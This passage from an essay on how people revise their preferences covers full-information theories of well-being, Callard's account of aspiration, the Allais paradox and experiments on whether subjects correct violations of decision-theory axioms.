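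She could avoid this by hearing all three arguments before accepting any, then dropping the conclusion she finds least convincing. *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022) discusses a similar choice. A filmgoer prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a third film, then has to revise her preferences to rank the third film above the arthouse film. She can keep either of her earlier preferences but not both. If she still prefers the arthouse film to the biopic, we may suppose she held that preference more strongly. The graduate's attitudes could also differ in strength already. If they do, they determine the result whatever order she hears the arguments in, and it is reasonable to say that she has discovered what she wanted. If all three arguments convince her equally, or if she is always most convinced by the one she heard first, her earlier attitudes don't determine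 the result.

When the result depends on the order, there may be no fact about which career she really wanted all along. Nesov could insist that one order is correct and the others distort her preference. He would then need something in her preference to determine which order is correct, but we were using the order to find out what her preference was.

She may still have reason to listen, because some conclusions may be the same whatever order she hears the arguments in. If she rejects the insurance office every time, for example, she has probably learned something about what she wants. Filling the gaps in her preferences at random might have sent her back there.

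### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers try to settle in advance which conditions reveal a person's real ends. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the relevant facts without anyone praising or blaming her. He expected this to remove desires acquired in certain ways, such as a man's exaggerated desire for money because he grew up poor, or a woman's dislike of all dogs because one bit her.

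Brandt's test can apply to a terminal desire that neither of Hume's two exceptions covers. The woman in Hubin's example wants to turn on taps for its own sake and has no false belief about them. But if she repeatedly pictured dry taps, her desire might fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational.

It's less clear that a desire is at fault just because vivid information would destroy it. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who pictured what was going on in his companions' digestive tracts might stop wanting to dine with them. That doesn't show that anything was wrong with wanting company at dinner. So Brandt may have described how to get rid of desires rather than how to find out which ones deserve criticism.

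Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), instead takes a person's good to be what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and reasoned perfectly. In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie, acting as his adviser, might want nothing to drink for himself but would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The example is persuasive partly because it concerns a means. Both Lonnies want the actual one to feel better, and the adviser knows how. Railton's theory also applies to ends, where the adviser and the actual person may share no aim that would make the advice welcome.

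In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis similarly held that something is a value if we would be disposed to *desire to desire* it under ideal conditions, which require imagining it as fully as possible. None of these three theories depends on Smith's claim that all ideal reasoners would want the same things.

The theories assume that full information would lead one person to one result. David Velleman questioned this in a 1988 article on Brandt. People can represent the same fact vividly in many ways, and each way can move them differently. The graduate might learn about surgical training from a table of working hours, a surgeon's diary or a film, and all three could be accurate. Brandt needs a reason for counting her reaction to one of them as the rational one.

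David Sobel raised a related problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare lives, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, but remembering one life can make it hard to know what another is like. Part of what it is like to grow up in a traditional Amish community may be not knowing any other way of life, so someone who remembers a dozen other lives can't experience it as its members do. The adviser could live each life in turn, but the order might affect his judgement. He could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is hard to say how anyone would react, or why the reaction should have authority.

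The adviser may also have little in common with the person he advises. Sobel suggests that he might regard her ordinary life roughly as she would regard life after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that acquiring all this information could change someone's personality so much that she need not accept that the person she would become speaks for her. Railton's theory helps a little, because his adviser considers what would be good for the actual person in her own circumstances. But the graduate can still ask why she should trust someone who has had ten thousand careers and no longer cares about any of them.

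She might decide to trust him anyway. If she wants whatever she would want after full reflection, she has specified her vague end by naming a procedure instead of a career. She would then have her own reason to accept the result, provided the procedure has only one possible result. Another person might want to stay loyal to what she cares about now, regardless of what she would think if she knew everything. These theories give her no reason to change her mind unless she already accepts that her informed self has authority over her.

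### Learning to value something

Full-information theories ask what a person, as she already is, would want if she knew more. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes people trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. For example, a student takes a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music. She finds symphonies dull, so she promises herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end.

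Callard thinks that neither the chocolate nor a love of music fully explains what the student is doing. If she only wanted chocolate, she could buy some and skip the concert. She can't be acting from a love of music, because she doesn't have one yet. Callard says that she acts on a *proleptic* reason, which she regards as an incomplete version of a reason she expects to understand later. This differs from Nesov's proposal, since she isn't computing what a fixed preference implies. Her change isn't random either, because she can tell that she is getting better at appreciating the music.

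A Humean can say more simply that Callard's student has a higher-order preference to become a music lover, much as Bostrom's couple wanted to become loving parents, and that the class is a means to something she already wants. The student, however, thinks her present idea of loving music is inadequate. If the class left her with only a taste for impressing people at concerts, she might have become what she originally pictured and still conclude that she had failed. The Humean can account for this by saying that she wants to love music in whatever way experienced listeners do. But then she can identify what she wants only through other people, and she has to trust that they are right about it.

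That trust is the weak point. Someone joining a cult may also think he understands its teaching poorly and will make sense of it once he has given up his friends and his savings. His effort is just as sincere as the student's, and he too may end up content with what he has become. Callard can say that music is worth loving and the cult's teaching isn't, and most people would agree, but she would be relying on a claim about what is valuable that neither the student nor the recruit can yet check.

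## What people do when shown their own inconsistencies

Someone with inconsistent preferences can check the inconsistency for herself, without relying on anyone else's judgment. Whether she then changes her preferences is an empirical question. The most famous case is the statistician Leonard Savage, who found that his preferences violated one of his own axioms.

### Savage and the lottery tickets

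Savage built a theory of expected utility on axioms that include a close relative of Independence. According to Dietrich and colleagues, he said that he would mainly use these axioms "to police my own decision for consistency". In Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices. Savage gave this version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954):

| Choice | Gamble | What it offers |
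|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| First | 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing |
| Second | 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because they don't want to risk a guaranteed fortune. They also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is five times as large. Savage had both preferences.

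No utility function fits a preference for both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $2,500,000 a utility of 1, and $500,000 a utility of u. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 must have u > 0.10 + 0.89u, so u is above 10/11. Someone who prefers Gamble 4 must have 0.10 > 0.11u, so u is below 10/11.

Savage then imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and wrote down what each gamble would pay if a given ticket won:

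| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 wins, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. For the first eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. So Savage asked himself what he would prefer if he knew that one of those eleven tickets would win. He preferred $500,000 for certain to ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, so he kept his choice of Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

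He wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he granted that in one sense a subjective preference can't be an error. He compared himself to a man who is buying a car for over $2,000 and thinks another $94 for a radio is trifling, but then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

A less cautious person who preferred the ten chances in eleven could satisfy the axiom just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

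Allais did not think either choice was a mistake. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais was making a claim about how a rational person chooses, not just about how real people do. A defender of the common choices can say that the table leaves out what she gave up by choosing as she did. If ticket 1 wins and she has chosen Gamble 2, she has given up a fortune she was certain to get. If it wins and she has chosen Gamble 4, she has lost a prize she would probably not have won anyway. If she minds the first more, then "$0" covers two different outcomes, just as "home" did for Maurice, and she can consistently keep both choices.

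In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy. It compares a decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance, and the comparison is more convincing in some cases than in others.

### Executives and students hear the arguments

Savage had an obvious motive to side with his own axiom, so his change of mind is weak evidence about anyone else. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon published a study of a few dozen business executives. He gave them decisions likely to produce violations of several axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites this as early evidence that people find Transitivity convincing and want to correct their violations of it. But it criticizes the early studies for using small samples and weak incentives or none, and because experimenters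 often guided the revisions. An executive discussing his answers with a decision expert may change them out of politeness.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested how people respond to arguments for and against Savage's independence axiom. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's. People who had violated the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, while those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When everyone chose again, violations were still the most common pattern, so the arguments did not produce a general move towards the axiom.

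Bayle and colleagues note that two much larger experiments have since supported this result. In one of them, 147 volunteers at a German university chose between gambles for real money, with these results:

| First choices | People | Switched after reading the opposing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Violated the axiom | 60 | 32 began to obey it |
| Obeyed the axiom | 87 | 33 began to violate it |

The number of people who violated the axiom therefore hardly changed, from 60 to 61, although 65 people had switched sides. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse (Gambles 2 and 3), which nobody had defended, but after the arguments, 50 of the 61 showed Allais's pattern.

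A larger share of people followed the argument for the axiom (53%) than the argument against it (36%). Some may have switched just to please the experimenter, but that alone should have made both arguments equally effective, so the argument for the axiom did persuade people. The argument against it did too, so anyone who had heard only the argument for the axiom would have overestimated how far reflection favours it.

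### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any violations. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six rules as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, subjects could let it make a choice for them or make the choice themselves. For instance, if a subject selected Transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, she would automatically get A rather than C.

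The subjects then made 33 choices between actual lotteries. Whenever a subject had broken a rule she had selected, the experimenters showed her the rule and her choices side by side. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions might determine her pay.

Subjects selected the rules about 85% of the time. But those who selected a rule broke it as often as those who didn't. They resolved the resulting conflicts in different ways for different rules:

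| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice if the same options come up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep your choice when another option is removed (alpha) | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Keep your preference when a part shared by both lotteries changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
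| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with the better chance of a large prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases, subjects changed both the choices and the rule, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards. They say subjects who changed a choice were in effect taking their own advice, since those subjects had selected the rule themselves.

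To find out whether people would accept any rule they were offered, the experimenters also included the opposite of each one, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Subjects selected these only about 10% of the time. When an ordinary rule conflicted with their lottery choices and they changed only one of the two, they changed the choices 79% of the time and dropped the rule 21%. For the opposite rules, they changed their choices only 36% of the time. So the content of the rules mattered, but some people will adjust their choices to fit even a silly rule.

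This tendency could explain all of the revision towards Independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested that rule again with 500 people online. When people broke the rule they had selected, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether the rule was Independence or its opposite.

Misunderstanding may have mattered as well. The online subjects took a test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices and 17% dropped Independence. Those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% changed their choices and 30% dropped Independence). This is only a correlation, but we would not expect it if careful thought led people to accept the axiom.

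Fatigue probably explains some of the conflicts that people left unresolved, since after an hour they may have wanted to go home. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where subjects paid $1 to choose for themselves and had more conflicts to consider, the figure rose from 33% to 65%.

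### Slips and considered exceptions

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data using methods that account for the correlation between each person's answers. They compared each rule with its opposite and found a robust difference in revision for only two rules, alpha and Transitivity. In March 2025, they tested alpha online with 451 Americans. On average, people who had selected alpha and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for people who had selected and broken its opposite.

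This supports the original finding about alpha, but it is also a reason for caution. People left most of their violations of even this simple rule uncorrected. Also, 78% of subjects selected alpha and 51% selected its opposite, so many must have endorsed both. They may have misread the diagrams or been willing to have any rule determine their choices.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple rules but don't recognise violations of rules about mixed lotteries. They also say that people who keep violating Independence are better understood as rejecting it. These explanations are in tension, because someone who doesn't see that she has broken a rule hasn't rejected it. Gilboa would count her as rational in either case because she isn't embarrassed, but a critic with a clearer explanation might still persuade her.

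Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, think that Nielsen and Rehbeck made the rules look too attractive. Placing the rules next to absurd ones may have flattered them, and the diagrams gave no hint of why anyone might want to break them. Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules and picked lotteries in which a person might break a rule to avoid regret. One example uses a random number from 1 to 100, with these chances of falling in each range:

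| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two lotteries each give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is better by the last rule in Nielsen and Rehbeck's table. But someone who takes the first may get nothing and then see that the second would have paid her €30.

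In the main part of the experiment, 237 people in Bonn considered four rules, made choices, and then reviewed all their choices, including those that had broken no rule. Only 40% endorsed the rule about shared parts, which Savage's table relies on, whereas 82% had selected a similar rule in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Whether people agree with an axiom evidently depends a great deal on how an experimenter presents it.

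Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject ended up endorsing the rule and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 240 violations fit either definition, and 70% of them were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule except the one about better chances, where the two were about equal.

The 70% figure may be too high, because it counts as an intentional violator any subject who preferred to make her own choices, broke a rule, and then clicked through the review without changing anything. She might have been tired, or have liked choosing for herself without objecting to the rule. It is also unclear how much regret mattered. Some subjects saw the two payoffs for each number side by side, while others saw them in separate lists. Seeing them side by side should make regret easier to anticipate,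 but Herweg and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two formats.

The two recent studies seem to disagree about Transitivity, perhaps because they used different lotteries. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests, one lottery was clearly the best, so a subject who made circular choices probably wasn't paying attention. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that might give someone a reason to choose in a cycle. People may correct a cycle that came from carelessness and keep one that came from something they care about. If so, they draw the same distinction Dreier drew when he wanted to know whether Maurice really minded turning down the mountains.

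People also seem willing to revise when they have answered one question in two ways. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, presenting equivalent choices in different wordings. They then pointed out where a student's answers disagreed and let the student reconsider. On average, the new answers were more consistent with almost all the axioms. Herweg and colleagues report that this included Independence, when the students compared a one-stage gamble with an equivalent two-stage gamble. The students never saw an axiom, so they can't have been deferring to one, but telling them that two answers conflict hints that the answers ought to match.

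### A class on the ethics of eating meat

All these experiments concern attitudes to risk. Someone who switches from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 has changed how much risk she will accept for a larger prize, but she still wants money. Nobody asked the subjects to reconsider whether money was worth wanting or what they wanted it for.

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer came closer to people's ends in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control group, the ethics of charitable giving. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. The researchers later asked for the students' opinions, and they obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of them:

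| | Meat group | Charity group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Purchases that included meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases that included meat, after the class | 45% | 52% |

(The figures for purchases cover those of at least $4.99.)

Students might say what they think their teachers want to hear on a questionnaire, but they are less likely to buy lunch to please their teachers. The study therefore gives better evidence of a lasting effect outside the classroom than the lottery experiments do, though the evidence is still limited. The researchers also tried to measure food choices with vouchers, but few students used them and the researchers could not detect an effect. They also could not tell which part of the teaching made the difference, so the video or the other students may have had more influence than the article's argument.

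Even if the argument was responsible, the receipts don't show what it changed. Suppose it said that causing suffering without a good reason is wrong, and that factory farms cause great suffering for the sake of a pleasant taste. Three students might then stop buying chicken for different reasons:

- One has always wanted to avoid causing needless suffering, and has just learned how farmers keep chickens. She has a new belief and the same end, like Hume's man who learns that a fruit tastes bad.
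- Another knew all about farming but did not care about chickens. After the discussion, she cares about them for their own sake, so she has a new terminal preference.
- The last enjoys chicken as much as ever and is afraid that her classmates will see her eating it. For her, avoiding meat is a means to their approval.

Further tests could help tell these students apart. If students who already knew the facts about farming changed their purchases as much as the others, new information would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also offer the students a private meal of chicken from a farm where the birds live well. The student who fears her classmates would probably accept, and so might the one who only wanted to avoid causing suffering. The student who now cares about chickens for their own sake might refuse, because the farmer still kills them.

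But she might say that she had always cared about animals and had never thought of chickens as animals that mattered. She would then be describing the change as a discovery about an end she already had. To check this, a researcher would have to know what she wanted before the class, perhaps in more detail than she knew herself.
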